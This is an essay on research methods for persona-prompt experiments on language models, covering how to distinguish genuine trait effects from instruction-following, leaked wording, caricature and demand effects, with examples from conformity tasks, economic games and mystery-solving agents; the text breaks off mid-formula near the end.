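# Separating trait effects from instruction-following and leaked wording in persona experiments on language models

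## What a persona experiment measures and what else could explain the result

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. A persona prompt is a text, usually short, that describes the person or character the model should be before it does a task. Researchers use these prompts to simulate survey respondents, customers or players of economic games, and to find out how a personality changes what a model chooses. When the choice changes with the persona, they usually conclude that the attribute described in the persona caused the change. That conclusion needs an argument, because several other processes can produce the same change.

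Many of these experiments take their attributes from the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. It rates people on five scales: openness (curiosity, a taste for the new), conscientiousness (order, persistence), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (warmth, cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). A trait here is a disposition that shapes behaviour across many situations. Someone high in agreeableness, for example, tends to be easy to work with, slow to quarrel with a neighbour and quick to forgive a friend who turns up late.

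### The standard design

The usual experiment has two persona prompts, one for each end of a trait, and a task that ends in a choice a researcher can count, such as how much money to hand over or whether to agree with a claim. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the researcher runs the task many times under each prompt. The result is the difference in how often the model makes a given choice under the two prompts. Many experiments also include runs with no persona.

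Persona prompts differ in whether they explicitly instruct the model. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which compares models' self-reports with their behaviour, borrows templates from three earlier studies. One template only describes a character: "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Another mentions a task and tells the model how to respond. It opens with "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description" and then lists the same adjectives in the first person.

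Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, applied the design to several classic psychology experiments, including Solomon Asch's study of conformity. Asch's participants picked which of three lines of clearly different lengths matched a reference line. The other people in the room worked for the experimenter, and on the critical trials they all gave the same wrong answer first. Bose uses a baseline in which people follow the majority on about 37 percent of such trials. In the version for models, five scripted participants write their answers into a shared transcript before the model answers. The high-agreeableness persona is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and the low-agreeableness persona is "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". When the prompt named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, sided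 with the wrong majority on 0.4 percent of critical trials without a persona and on 46.2 percent with the high-agreeableness persona.

### Rival explanations

Most researchers hope to find a trait effect, in which the persona sentence gives the model a disposition towards warmth and cooperation, and that disposition sways its answer when a group agrees on the wrong line. But the model could give the same answer by following an instruction, without any general disposition. "Values group harmony highly" is close to an order for this task, and the model could infer what it implies here and do it.

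Lexical leakage, a cruder explanation, is an overlap between the words of the persona prompt and the response that the researcher measures. For example, the phrase "comfortable disagreeing with others" comes before a task that measures disagreement with others. The association between the words may be enough to produce the response, without the model working out what the persona implies. Leakage and instruction-following usually occur together, but rewording the prompt can separate them. "Keeps the peace at family dinners" shares no telling word with the line task but still implies going along with others. If the model still conforms after that change, leakage doesn't fully explain the result, but instruction-following still could. Bose acknowledges the overlap and treats every persona result as the effect of two particular sentences, making no claim about agreeableness.

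A model may also enact a caricature, an exaggerated and stereotyped version of the trait. Another of Bose's experiments was designed to test the effect of an unasked favour. A scripted peer either does the model the favour or does not, and then makes a burdensome request. The agreeable persona complied every time and the disagreeable one almost never, with or without the favour. A group of agreeable people would not behave so uniformly.

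Demand effects are changes in behaviour caused by cues about what the experimenter expects to find. The name of the experiment is one such cue. The persona is a less obvious one, because a remark about group harmony just before a task with a unanimous group makes the hypothesis easy to guess.

Incidental differences in phrasing could also explain the result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of language-model research in psychology, opens with a study in which Oh and Demberg reversed many of the models' moral preferences by changing the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Two persona sentences may likewise produce different choices because of their length, their punctuation or one odd word.

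Finally, any persona might shift behaviour, regardless of the traits it describes. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. In one version of the task, the model refused in 23.8 percent of runs without a persona, 2.5 percent with the agreeable persona and 1.9 percent with the disagreeable one. The two opposite descriptions had nearly the same effect, so agreeableness cannot explain the drop. Bose notes that the proper control would be a persona with a name but no trait content, and had not yet run it. The problem is worst for experiments that compare a high-trait persona with no persona, because comparing high-trait and low-trait personas cancels any shift common to both.

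These explanations make different predictions once a researcher changes the words, the task or the stated purpose.

| Explanation | Reword the persona | Use a task the prompt gives no hint about | Change the stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait effect | Survives any wording that describes the same trait | Appears where the trait should matter and nowhere else | Little change |
| Instruction-following | Survives if the new wording still implies the action | Disappears | Little change, unless the purpose implies a different action |
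| Lexical leakage | Shrinks or disappears once the shared words go | Disappears, unless the new task shares other words with the prompt | Little change |
| Caricature | Survives | Appears, but too strong, too uniform and often in the wrong places | Little change |
| Demand effect | Survives if the hypothesis is still easy to guess | Appears only where the hypothesis is easy to guess | Large change |
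| Chance of wording | Changes size or even direction between paraphrases | No consistent pattern | May change, as with any edit |
| Presence of a persona | Survives, even with a neutral persona | Same shift for high and low personas | Little change |

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and no single column distinguishes all of them. For instance, an effect that persists after rewording could still come from a trait, instruction-following, a caricature or a demand effect.

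### A trait effect as a pattern across tasks

A usable definition of a trait effect therefore has to cover a pattern of results. For each task *i*, let *d(i)* be the share of responses that make a given choice under the high-trait persona minus that share under the low-trait persona. A persona prompt produces a trait effect when *d(i)* has the predicted sign on tasks the prompt doesn't hint at, stays near zero on tasks where the trait should not matter, and keeps this pattern when the researcher rewords the prompt. For the agreeable persona, the first group of tasks might include splitting money with a stranger or answering an angry customer. Agreeableness should not affect the choice between a faster and a slower route to the same place.

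Researchers have to record their predictions before they collect the data, because "agreeable" can fit many different behaviors. Lin describes simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority orders the subject to give a learner electric shocks. Models with a high-agreeableness prompt disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt, and many quit before the learner showed any distress. An agreeable person might obey the experimenter to avoid friction or refuse out of concern for the learner, so a researcher who hadn't recorded a prediction could count either result as a success.

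This way of thinking comes from the psychology of testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to show that a test measures something like anxiety, for which no single observable criterion exists. They called such an attribute a construct and tied it to statements that a person who has it will, in situation X, act in manner Y with a certain probability. In their example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (.45) and with an established anxiety scale (.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. A single conformity rate under a persona prompt, like the palm-sweating correlation on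 its own, fits more than one explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl also warned that agreement can be too strong. They wrote that a test item correlating .95 with age among schoolchildren is suspect because real groups overlap. A result in which one persona complies every time and another almost never does looks suspect by the same standard.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this into a procedure. Convergent validity requires that different methods of measuring one trait agree. Discriminant validity requires that measures of different traits do not agree too much. The paper treats every test as a "trait-method unit" because a score always mixes the trait with the peculiarities of the method. Estimating how much each contributes requires measuring several traits, each with several methods. In older data on schoolchildren,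 classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty but only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test, so the method mattered far more than the trait. In a persona experiment, the prompt and the task format are both part of the method, so agreement among ten questionnaire items under one persona sentence is weak evidence of a trait effect.

A recent experiment amounts to a discriminant test of persona prompts. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, switched a simulated user between high and low appetite for risk and watched a choice that should have nothing to do with it: a phone case in vivid tangerine or in muted pewter, at the same price and with the same fit. Their measure is the total variation distance between the two sets of answers,

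*S* = TV( π(· | high risk), π(· | low risk) ),

where π is the model's distribution over the options. With two options this is simply the absolute difference in how often the model picks tangerine, and the researchers counted anything above 0.15, or 15 percentage points, as a shift. When the prompt left colour out, unrelated choices of this sort shifted in all thirteen models of their main tests. Ren and colleagues do not count that as a failure, since nothing in the prompt fixed the colour preference. The harder condition added a statement that the user had no consistent leaning. Across 477 held-out scenarios, which covered risk with colour and patience with sound, between 37.7 and 76.3 percent still shifted, depending on the model. A definite preference in the prompt brought the figure down to 3.6 percent or less.

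Chance wording does not explain this, because the direction agreed in 1,237 of the 1,240 cases where a scenario shifted both with and without the neutral statement. The stereotype that daring people like loud colours explains some of it, but personas that differed in patience also moved most choices between horizontal and vertical layouts, for which no obvious stereotype exists. The models correctly reported that the user had no preference, so a standard manipulation check, which asks whether the subject has taken in the treatment, would not have revealed the problem. In a simulated investment task, irrelevant colour labels on the brochures changed the estimated effect of the risk persona by 25.5 percentage points. An effect that spreads to tasks the prompt never mentions is therefore weak evidence of a trait unless the researcher also checks that it is absent from tasks the trait should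 not affect.

### Demand characteristics, and what is different about a model

The worry about experimenters' expectations has a separate origin. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, looked for tasks that unhypnotised people would refuse and found hardly any. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes giving subjects some 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, with 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Orne also asked acquaintances to do five push-ups. Those who had agreed to do him a favour asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?"

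Orne concluded that people in experiments try to be good subjects, which includes helping to confirm the hypothesis. He called all the cues that convey the hypothesis, from campus rumours to the procedure itself, demand characteristics. They can produce an effect without any treatment. In one small study, subjects sat for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich, without any sensory deprivation. Those who had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button in the room differed from a control group in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures. Orne thought it futile to look for an experiment without such cues and proposed measuring their influence instead. One of his methods was to have some subjects pretend to be hypnotised. If they behave like the hypnotised subjects, demand characteristics could account for the behaviour of both groups.

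The problem is worse with language models. Orne's students might have picked up rumours about a study, but a model's training text contains, as Bose notes, detailed descriptions of the classic experiments and their results. A model that conforms in the Asch task may be susceptible to something like social pressure, may have recognised the experiment and given the answer subjects are known to give, or may be repeating memorised statistics.

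Persona experiments also differ from human personality studies in what researchers can assign. Psychologists can't assign agreeableness to volunteers, so they measure the agreeableness volunteers already have and look for correlations. Researchers can assign a persona to a model at random, which is a real advantage, but that persona is a sentence. The experiment can directly establish the sentence's effect, while showing an effect of agreeableness requires the further evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for.

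Blinding hardly works either, according to Lin, because a model reads the treatment as part of a description and fills in the details left unstated. In a pricing study by Gui and Toubia, a model given a price of $8 instead of $5 inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. The resulting demand curve was implausible, with purchases at first rising as the price rose. Stating the other prices made them artificially prominent. Telling the model about the intervention restored a plausible curve, but Lin cautions that this may alter the process under study. In the same way, a sentence about agreeableness could also change the age, job or politics that the model fills in. The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat a thousand answers from one model as if they came from a thousand people.

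Lin proposes a "dual-validity" framework, which joins two traditions that psychologists have mostly kept apart. Psychometrics examines what a score means, while causal inference examines whether the treatment produced the change and how far the finding generalises. Persona experiments need both because the rate of conforming answers is both the measure of the trait and the outcome of the experiment. Stronger claims need more evidence. To claim that one sentence raises conformity in one model on the line task, a researcher mainly has to control wording, sampling settings and model version. To claim that agreeableness raises it, the researcher has to show that the manipulation and the measure concern agreeableness. A claim that agreeable people conform more needs human data as well, and a claim about why they do so needs evidence that the model's internal processes resemble theirs. Many persona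 papers have evidence for the first claim but state one of the stronger ones in their conclusions.

### Whether a prompted trait can be more than an instruction

A more basic disagreement is over what would count as a trait effect. One view is that a trait the researcher writes into the prompt is itself an instruction. On this view, "be agreeable" is a broader instruction than "agree with the group", and an experiment can test only how widely the model applies it. Bose's caution fits this view, though the paper leaves the question open. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, distinguishes more sharply between following an instruction, such as a request for pirate speech, and what it calls latent persona adherence, where the model must notice unprompted that thrift or a dietary restriction bears on a routine action. It presents the difference as fundamental, but it too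 is describing a difference in how far the model generalises from the prompt.

On the opposing view, the model infers a character and acts as that character would. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Their argument concerns that assistant, so extending it to a one-sentence persona is a further step, though a natural one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes something less fixed, a distribution of characters compatible with the text so far, which the model narrows as the dialogue goes on. On this account, the model treats "Values group harmony highly" as evidence about who is speaking.

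Held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in inducing the trait, can rule out a narrow instruction and leaked words, but they don't settle whether the model inferred a character or followed a broad instruction. A model that infers an agreeable character will share money with a stranger, but so will one that treats "be agreeable" as a broad instruction and reasons competently about what it requires. The two explanations differ more clearly in what they predict about choices unrelated to the instruction. An inferred character includes other preferences, so we would roughly expect the model's choice of phone case to change too, whereas an instruction about risk gives no reason for that change. The result of Ren and colleagues is therefore some evidence for inferred characters, though loose association between words might also produce it.

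Their internal measurements are harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues intervened on attention, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of its input, and found that the unwanted influence enters mainly when the model attends to the persona text again while comparing the options. Blocking that step cut the unwanted shifts by 72.1 to 87.8 percent but also weakened the persona's intended effect. This looks more like consulting a description than having taken on a character. But *Role-Play with Large Language Models* already rejects the comparison with an actor who has studied a part in advance, and a distribution that the model recomputes from the text at each step would probably produce similar internal measurements.

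The operational definition deliberately leaves that question open, since it requires only the pattern across tasks. A comparison group could help answer it. A model under a persona prompt resembles Orne's pretenders, who were told to act hypnotised, and an experiment made up entirely of pretenders has nobody to compare them with. The comparison group would be models that have the trait without being given a sentence that states it, which is a good reason to induce traits through biographies, stories or training.

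## Experiments that state the trait outright, and the caricatures they produce

Researchers who write a trait into the prompt often look for its effects in economic games. A common one is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate.

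An early study shows why the wording of such prompts matters. Suzuki and Arita (2023), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, treated short personality descriptions as genes. A language model predicted how a person fitting each description would play the prisoner's dilemma. Descriptions that earned more points spread through the population, and the model occasionally edited a description to make it slightly more cooperative or selfish. The words in the evolved descriptions matched how the agents carrying them played. This may be because the model understood the personalities, or only because it associated words like "cooperative" with cooperating.

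### Agreeableness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, tested three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1. If only one player defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. The models played 100 trials of ten rounds against simple programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat started by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move. Grim trigger cooperated until the model defected, then defected for the rest of the game.

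Before the games, each model filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire 20 times. The models' average agreeableness was between 4.24 and 4.27 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.66 in human data. Each model then played with no personality in the prompt, with its own five scores, and with one of those scores replaced by 1 or 5.

With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less than under any other setting. Setting agreeableness to 5 had a smaller effect. GPT-4o cooperated more with the defecting and random programs and earned less on average than under any other personality setting, while GPT-5 was more guarded against them. Changing the other four traits made little difference, though GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated slightly less with those two programs when extraversion was 1. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent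 Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), which altered models' internal activations, found a similar trade-off between cooperation and exploitability.

A trait effect and lexical leakage would both produce this result, in which agreeableness matters and the other traits hardly do. It looks like the discriminant pattern that Campbell and Fiske asked for, but the prompt explained every score in a sentence. A score of 5 for agreeableness became "highly cooperative and trusting, strongly prioritizing harmony and others' well-being", and the options in the game were "Cooperate" and "Defect". None of the sentences for the other four traits names an action.

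The word "cooperative" also appears in conditions that did not manipulate agreeableness. Agreeableness scores between 3.5 and 4.5 produced the phrase "generally cooperative and trusting", and all three models had scored in that range. The phrase therefore appeared in the prompts that gave a model its own personality and in all eight conditions that changed another trait. That phrase alone could explain the extra cooperation over the condition with no personality. The small effects of the other four traits also hold only for models whose prompts already called them cooperative.

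### Other games and other wordings

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) compared two wordings of the same trait. The experiment used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. The proposer had €40 and could either split it evenly or keep €32 and offer €8. The trait was the Dark Factor of Personality, which measures how far people put their own gain above others' interests. Prompts described five levels of it, and 17 open-weight models played both roles, making more than 400,000 decisions. Even splits fell from 91.2 percent of offers at the lowest level to 16.8 percent at the highest. Responders changed much less, accepting the €8 in 68.9 percent of runs at the lowest level, 91.6 percent in the middle and 75.4 percent at the highest.

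The researchers then gave five of the models more explicit wording. The original text for the lowest level describes someone who prioritises "fairness and cooperation over personal gain". The explicit version for proposers ends with "offering a 50:50 split feels right", which names one of the two options. For responders at the highest level, the new text describes €8 as "objectively better" than nothing. With the explicit wording, the correlation between trait level and a fair offer strengthened from −0.57 to −0.70, and the correlation between trait level and acceptance among responders reversed from −0.29 to +0.46.

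That reversal is hard to reconcile with a stable disposition, because the trait and its five levels had not changed. It fits instruction-following well, since the explicit text states what a selfish responder should do. But the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the explicit condition also added a line to the game itself, for instance reminding responders that this was their only chance to punish greed.

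Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, used short character sketches in Portuguese. The payoffs matched those in the study by Sakai and colleagues, with "Split" for cooperating and "Steal" for defecting, but the players talked before each choice. Four small open-weight models each played 20 characters against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona. Each model played one 15-round game per character at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 160 games.

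Both players chose Split in about 74 percent of rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, cooperated almost regardless of character. Self-interested characters exploited their partner more often than generous ones did, and the group Leon and colleagues call analytical had the fewest mutual splits. But that group has only two characters, and one is a gambler who would rather risk everything for a big win.

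Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality. Their prisoner's dilemma labels the actions Option A and Option B, so no action shares a word with the persona. The paper introduces the numbers as payoffs, but they work as penalties. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator gets a penalty of 10 and the defector gets none. In Vietnamese, pairs of "cooperative" GPT-4o and Mistral Large players strongly tended to defect. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes misread the penalties as something to maximise. With neutral labels, a model has to work out which option is cooperative, and it can get this wrong.

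They also ran a public goods game, where three players each choose "Contribute" or "Keep". A contribution costs 10 points, and the game multiplies the pool by a factor *r* and shares it equally. If *k* players contribute, player *i* earns

π*ᵢ* = 10*rk*/3 − 10*sᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is 1 for a contributor and 0 for anyone else. Selfish personas contributed in about 2 percent of decisions with Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 1 percent with Mistral Large and never with GPT-4o. The researchers set *r* to 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. At 2.9 a contribution costs the player only a third of a point and gives each of the others 9.67.

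### The prompts, phrase by phrase

The table sets phrases from these prompts beside the options in each game. The phrases from Leon and colleagues are translations.

| Experiment and options | Phrase in the persona | What the phrase gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues: Cooperate or Defect | "highly cooperative" | The name of the action |
| Same game | "trusting" | An expectation that the other player will cooperate |
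| Same game | "others' well-being" | The action, once the model reads the payoffs: cooperating always gives the opponent 3 or 4 points more |
| Same game | "highly competitive and skeptical" | The opposite of cooperating, without the word "Defect" |
| Same game | "strongly prioritizing self-interest" | The better-paid action in any single round, which is "Defect" |
| Same game | "strongly preferring solitude and quiet environments" (low extraversion) | Nothing |
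| Ferraz and colleagues: 50:50 or 80:20 split | "offering a 50:50 split feels right" | The option itself |
| Same game | "fairness and cooperation over personal gain" | The even split, without naming it |
| Leon and colleagues: Split or Steal | refuses to take advantage of anyone, even at a loss | A rule against "Steal" |
| Same game | a shy biology student from a small village | Very little, although the sketch adds that she avoids conflict at all costs |
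| Huynh and colleagues: Option A or Option B | "selfish" | The action, but only after the model has worked out the penalties |

Instructions around the persona can turn a description into an order. The prompt by Sakai and colleagues ends with guidelines, one of which reads "Respond based on how someone with your characteristics might naturally approach this situation." A model that looks for the action matching its description is following that instruction. The game text also sets a competing goal of collecting as many points as possible, but GPT-4o with agreeableness at 5 gave up points to act in character.

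Kao and Volkova's *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* uses the barest trait prompt in this group of studies, "You have High Agreeableness", with "Low" or another trait substituted as needed. The prompt gives no adjectives and doesn't describe how such a person would behave, so the model has to supply the content. Kao and Volkova gave six small models a 50-item personality questionnaire 100 times per trait and level. High agreeableness produced scores between 4.42 and 5.00, while low agreeableness produced scores from 1.21 for GPT-4o Mini to 3.39 for Claude 3 Haiku. Even with low agreeableness, several models resisted endorsing the item "Insult people", and Gemma 2 every time gave an answer that didn't fit the trait.

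These are questionnaire answers, so they don't show how the bare prompt would affect a game. They suggest that the trait's name alone can change how a model describes itself, and that models resist low agreeableness when the prompt doesn't spell out what it involves. There was no sign of resistance in the game by Sakai and colleagues, where the prompt did spell it out.

Word association can't account for all of their results either. The description "highly cooperative" was the same against every opponent, yet it increased GPT-5's cooperation less than GPT-4o's against programs that defected. GPT-5 must have used the history of the game as well. The results for the self-interest prompt are more puzzling. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in all ten rounds earns 14 points, while cooperating for nine and defecting in the last earns 32. With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5 often did the latter.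 When the prompt described it as "strongly prioritizing self-interest", it defected throughout and earned less than half as much. That looks more like acting out hostility than pursuing self-interest. But in textbook game theory, two perfectly selfish players who know which round is the last should always defect, so the model could have been applying that result.

### Individuation and exaggeration

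A model that plays a disagreeable person by defecting every time may be exaggerating the trait. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a way to measure this kind of caricature in written text. It defines a caricature as a simulated response that is both individuated and exaggerated. A response is individuated if one can tell it apart from an unspecified person's response, and exaggerated if it focuses on the persona's distinguishing features at the expense of the topic. Individuation alone is harmless, because real groups differ. In one example, GPT-4 commented on computers and electronics, writing about computers as "a person" but mostly about identity as "a nonbinary person".

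The calculation needs three sets of 100 texts: the persona on the topic, an unspecified person on the topic, and the persona with no topic. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To measure individuation, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on 80 percent of the embeddings from the first two sets to tell those sets apart. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 20 percent, and guessing would score 0.5.

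For exaggeration, they found the words that statistically separate the persona-only texts from the topic-only texts. They took the average embedding of the persona's words and subtracted that of the topic's words, which gives an axis *V* pointing from topic to persona. Let *c* be the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and *V*, that is, how closely the texts point in the persona's direction. Then

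exaggeration = [*c*(persona, topic) − *c*(person, topic)] / [*c*(persona, no topic) − *c*(person, topic)].

A score of 0 means the persona's response stuck to the topic as closely as the unspecified person's did. A score of 1 means the response was as full of the persona as it would have been without a topic.

They applied this to 15 personas in simulated forum posts and interviews. The classifier did better than chance for every persona, and in the interviews its accuracy was above 95 percent for all of them. In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health produced much more exaggeration than specific ones. These results are dated, since they concern the GPT-4 of 2023, and they cover only texts about demographic groups. The measure can also miss stereotypes. Simulated women scored low even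 though their texts contained gender stereotypes, including one writer's delight in her new vacuum cleaner.

A score based on text can indicate a strong persona in agents whose decisions hardly change, as the responders in the study by Ferraz and colleagues illustrate. As the dark-factor level rose, the models' justifications shifted steadily from fairness to self-interest in both roles. The share of all justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89 to 9 percent. Yet responders accepted the €8 about as readily as before.

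### Caricature in choices

Choice data has an advantage over text because people have played the same games. Exaggeration can then be defined as a larger effect than the trait has in people, and individuation as a choice rate that differs from the rate without a persona. Several results from recent experiments suggest caricature, though each could have another explanation.

The most visible sign of caricature is a rate at or near 0 or 100 percent. In Bose's reciprocity task, the persona fixed compliance at 100 percent or close to zero, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 always defected at agreeableness 1. In the ultimatum game, 12 of the 17 open-weight models made selfish offers more than 99 percent of the time at high dark-factor levels. Ferraz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 in a smaller follow-up. Both models split evenly every time at the two lowest levels and never at the other three, including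 the middle level, which describes someone who balances self-interest with the interests of others. In the human data, 80.8 percent of all proposers chose the even split.

An extreme rate can also come from a low temperature setting. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and low values amplify whatever the model already favours, so a mild preference can look close to absolute. Suppose a model favours one of two options by 60 to 40 at temperature 1. At temperature *T* the odds become (60/40)^(1/*T*), so the model picks its favourite 62 percent of the time at 0.8 and 88 percent of the time at 0.2. Ferraz and colleagues ran their open-weight models at both 0.2 and 0.8 and found almost no difference. Those models also stated their decision before justifying it, so randomness in the reasoning had little chance to affect the decision. Their underlying preferences were therefore probably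 extreme already.

Low variance under one prompt adds nothing to an extreme rate, because a yes-or-no choice made at rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as *p* nears 0 or 1. Uniformity is more informative when it appears between agents or between different personas. Huynh and colleagues found that three selfish players in the public goods game soon made nearly identical choices, while cooperative players' choices remained mixed for longer.

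Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo all 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits. Each resulting personality decided ten times whether to share each of 50 news reports about protests and violence in the Philippines. A statistical test sorted the 32 personalities into just two groups, one sharing the news about 5 percent of the time and the other about 82 percent. The model is old, and a single yes-or-no question can't reveal differences that might matter elsewhere. Still, anyone who used these agents to simulate a varied population would have had something closer to two kinds of people.

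Sakai and colleagues conclude that each of their models has a stable personality because its questionnaire scores varied less than people's, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.39 compared with 0.66 to 0.90. But the human figures measure differences between people, while the model figures measure variation when one model answers the same questions 20 times. The fair comparison would be with one person retaking the questionnaire.

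Effect sizes give the most direct evidence of exaggeration. Ferraz and colleagues compared their model proposers with people from an earlier study who had played the same game and completed a dark-factor questionnaire. Among people, fair offers fell from 90.0 percent in the lowest fifth of the scale to 34.4 percent in the highest. The models' decline was about a third steeper. In the regression, a one-standard-deviation rise in the trait multiplied the odds of a fair offer by 0.510 in people and by 0.216 in the models.

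Part of that gap may come from the prompts, however. The text for the highest level describes a person who may "even derive satisfaction from the suffering of others", which is probably worse than the typical person who scores in the top fifth on a questionnaire. Ferraz and colleagues checked that the five descriptions are about equally far apart in meaning, but evenly spaced descriptions can still cover too extreme a range.

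The same caution applies to the prisoner's dilemma. In the human data that Sakai and colleagues cite, agreeableness has a standard deviation of 0.72, so a score of 1 lies 3.7 standard deviations below the mean. Hardly anyone scores that low, and nobody knows how such a person would play. A model that never cooperates under that description may be exaggerating the trait or accurately carrying out an extreme request. To tell which, researchers would need to test personas within the ordinary human range, such as a score of 3, and compare their play with that of people who have the same score.

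A caricature may also change several traits at once when they should vary separately. The word "agreeable" could make a model act like a generally nice person, who is also diligent and calm. Kao and Volkova scored only the trait named in the prompt, so their results can't show whether the others moved too. In the split-or-steal experiment, four of the five characters in the prosocial group are low in neuroticism as well as high in agreeableness, so we can't attribute a difference between groups to either trait alone.

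### What control is worth

Stating the trait outright in the prompt shows that the prompt controls the model's choice, but not why, because the same few words describe the trait, name or imply the action, and encourage an extreme performance.

Developers of negotiating agents may care only about controlling behavior. If the words "highly cooperative" make an agent cooperate, its developer has little need to know why, as long as the agent will only ever face the task on which it was tested.

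The case for stating the trait outright is weaker for an agent that will face situations other than the tested one. The dark-factor prompts that cut fair offers by 74 percentage points had little effect on the same models when they were responding to an offer, and "cooperative" players often defected in Vietnamese. For a known task, a rule such as "Cooperate until the other player defects twice" is shorter and more exact than a personality, and it avoids the losses that GPT-4o suffered by cooperating with an opponent that always defected. A personality is worth writing into a prompt if it also guides the agent in situations the developer didn't foresee, but experiments that state the trait outright leave open whether it does.

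Stronger control over a trait can make a simulation of people less accurate. In the ultimatum game, the explicit wording made responders' choices depend more strongly on the trait, but it also moved their acceptance rates further from human rates in all five models.

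## Removing the words that name the action

If a persona prompt contains "highly cooperative" and the game offers "Cooperate", an obvious test is to remove the phrase, keep the rest of the character and measure how much of the effect remains. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) ran this kind of test in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, using agents that investigate a mystery. To find out which persona effects were stable enough to be worth removing, they first built one game and told it as three different stories.

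### One game, three stories

In the medical story the agent is a student tracing a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In the IT story it is a support engineer with an urgent ticket, and in the crime story a detective investigating the theft of a diamond from a Victorian mansion. All three games have six locations and four stages, and at every turn the agent picks from a menu with the same four kinds of action: read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. The agent can use each source only once per stage. Between stages the program erases everything from the agent's memory except its last answer.

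The ten personas come from theories of learning styles. Each prompt contains a description of the character, a one- or two-sentence reminder for each stage, and the game instructions. Only the game instructions change between stories. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B each played seven scenarios per story with every persona, three times each, for a total of 1,890 sessions. All three models were old by the time the paper appeared in July 2026.

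The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in the shares of reading, talking and testing as the persona did. The one exception was moving, the fourth action, where Llama's persona explained slightly more than the story (25 percent against 21). All three models read most in the IT story, talked most in the medical one and tested most in the crime one. Adapting to the story this way didn't always help, since GPT-4o tended to do worse in the medical story the more it talked. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that a fourth story, set in a kitchen, would produce more talking than the average of the other three (21.3 percent of actions against 17.7).

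Personas still had large effects within a story, where success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the persona. But a classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one story was right only 10.4 percent of the time when tested on another, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. When the classifier was moved from the IT story to the medical one, it labelled 96.7 percent of sessions "social collaborative", the persona that prefers to learn by talking to people. Hardly anyone talks in the IT story, so an ordinary amount of talking in the medical story was probably enough to get a session that label. A persona could therefore keep its effect relative to the others and still be mislabelled by a classifier like this one.

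### The Behavioral Consistency Index

A better measure would ask whether a persona differs from the other personas in the same way in every story. The Behavioral Consistency Index, or BCI, does this with 16 features of play, including the share of each action and how many of the available characters the agent spoke to. Let *b* be a persona's average on feature *f* in story *g*, and let *μ* and *σ* be the mean and standard deviation of that feature in that story. The standardised score is

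*z* = (*b* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Each persona then has a profile of 16 such scores in each story, and the index is the average correlation between its profiles:

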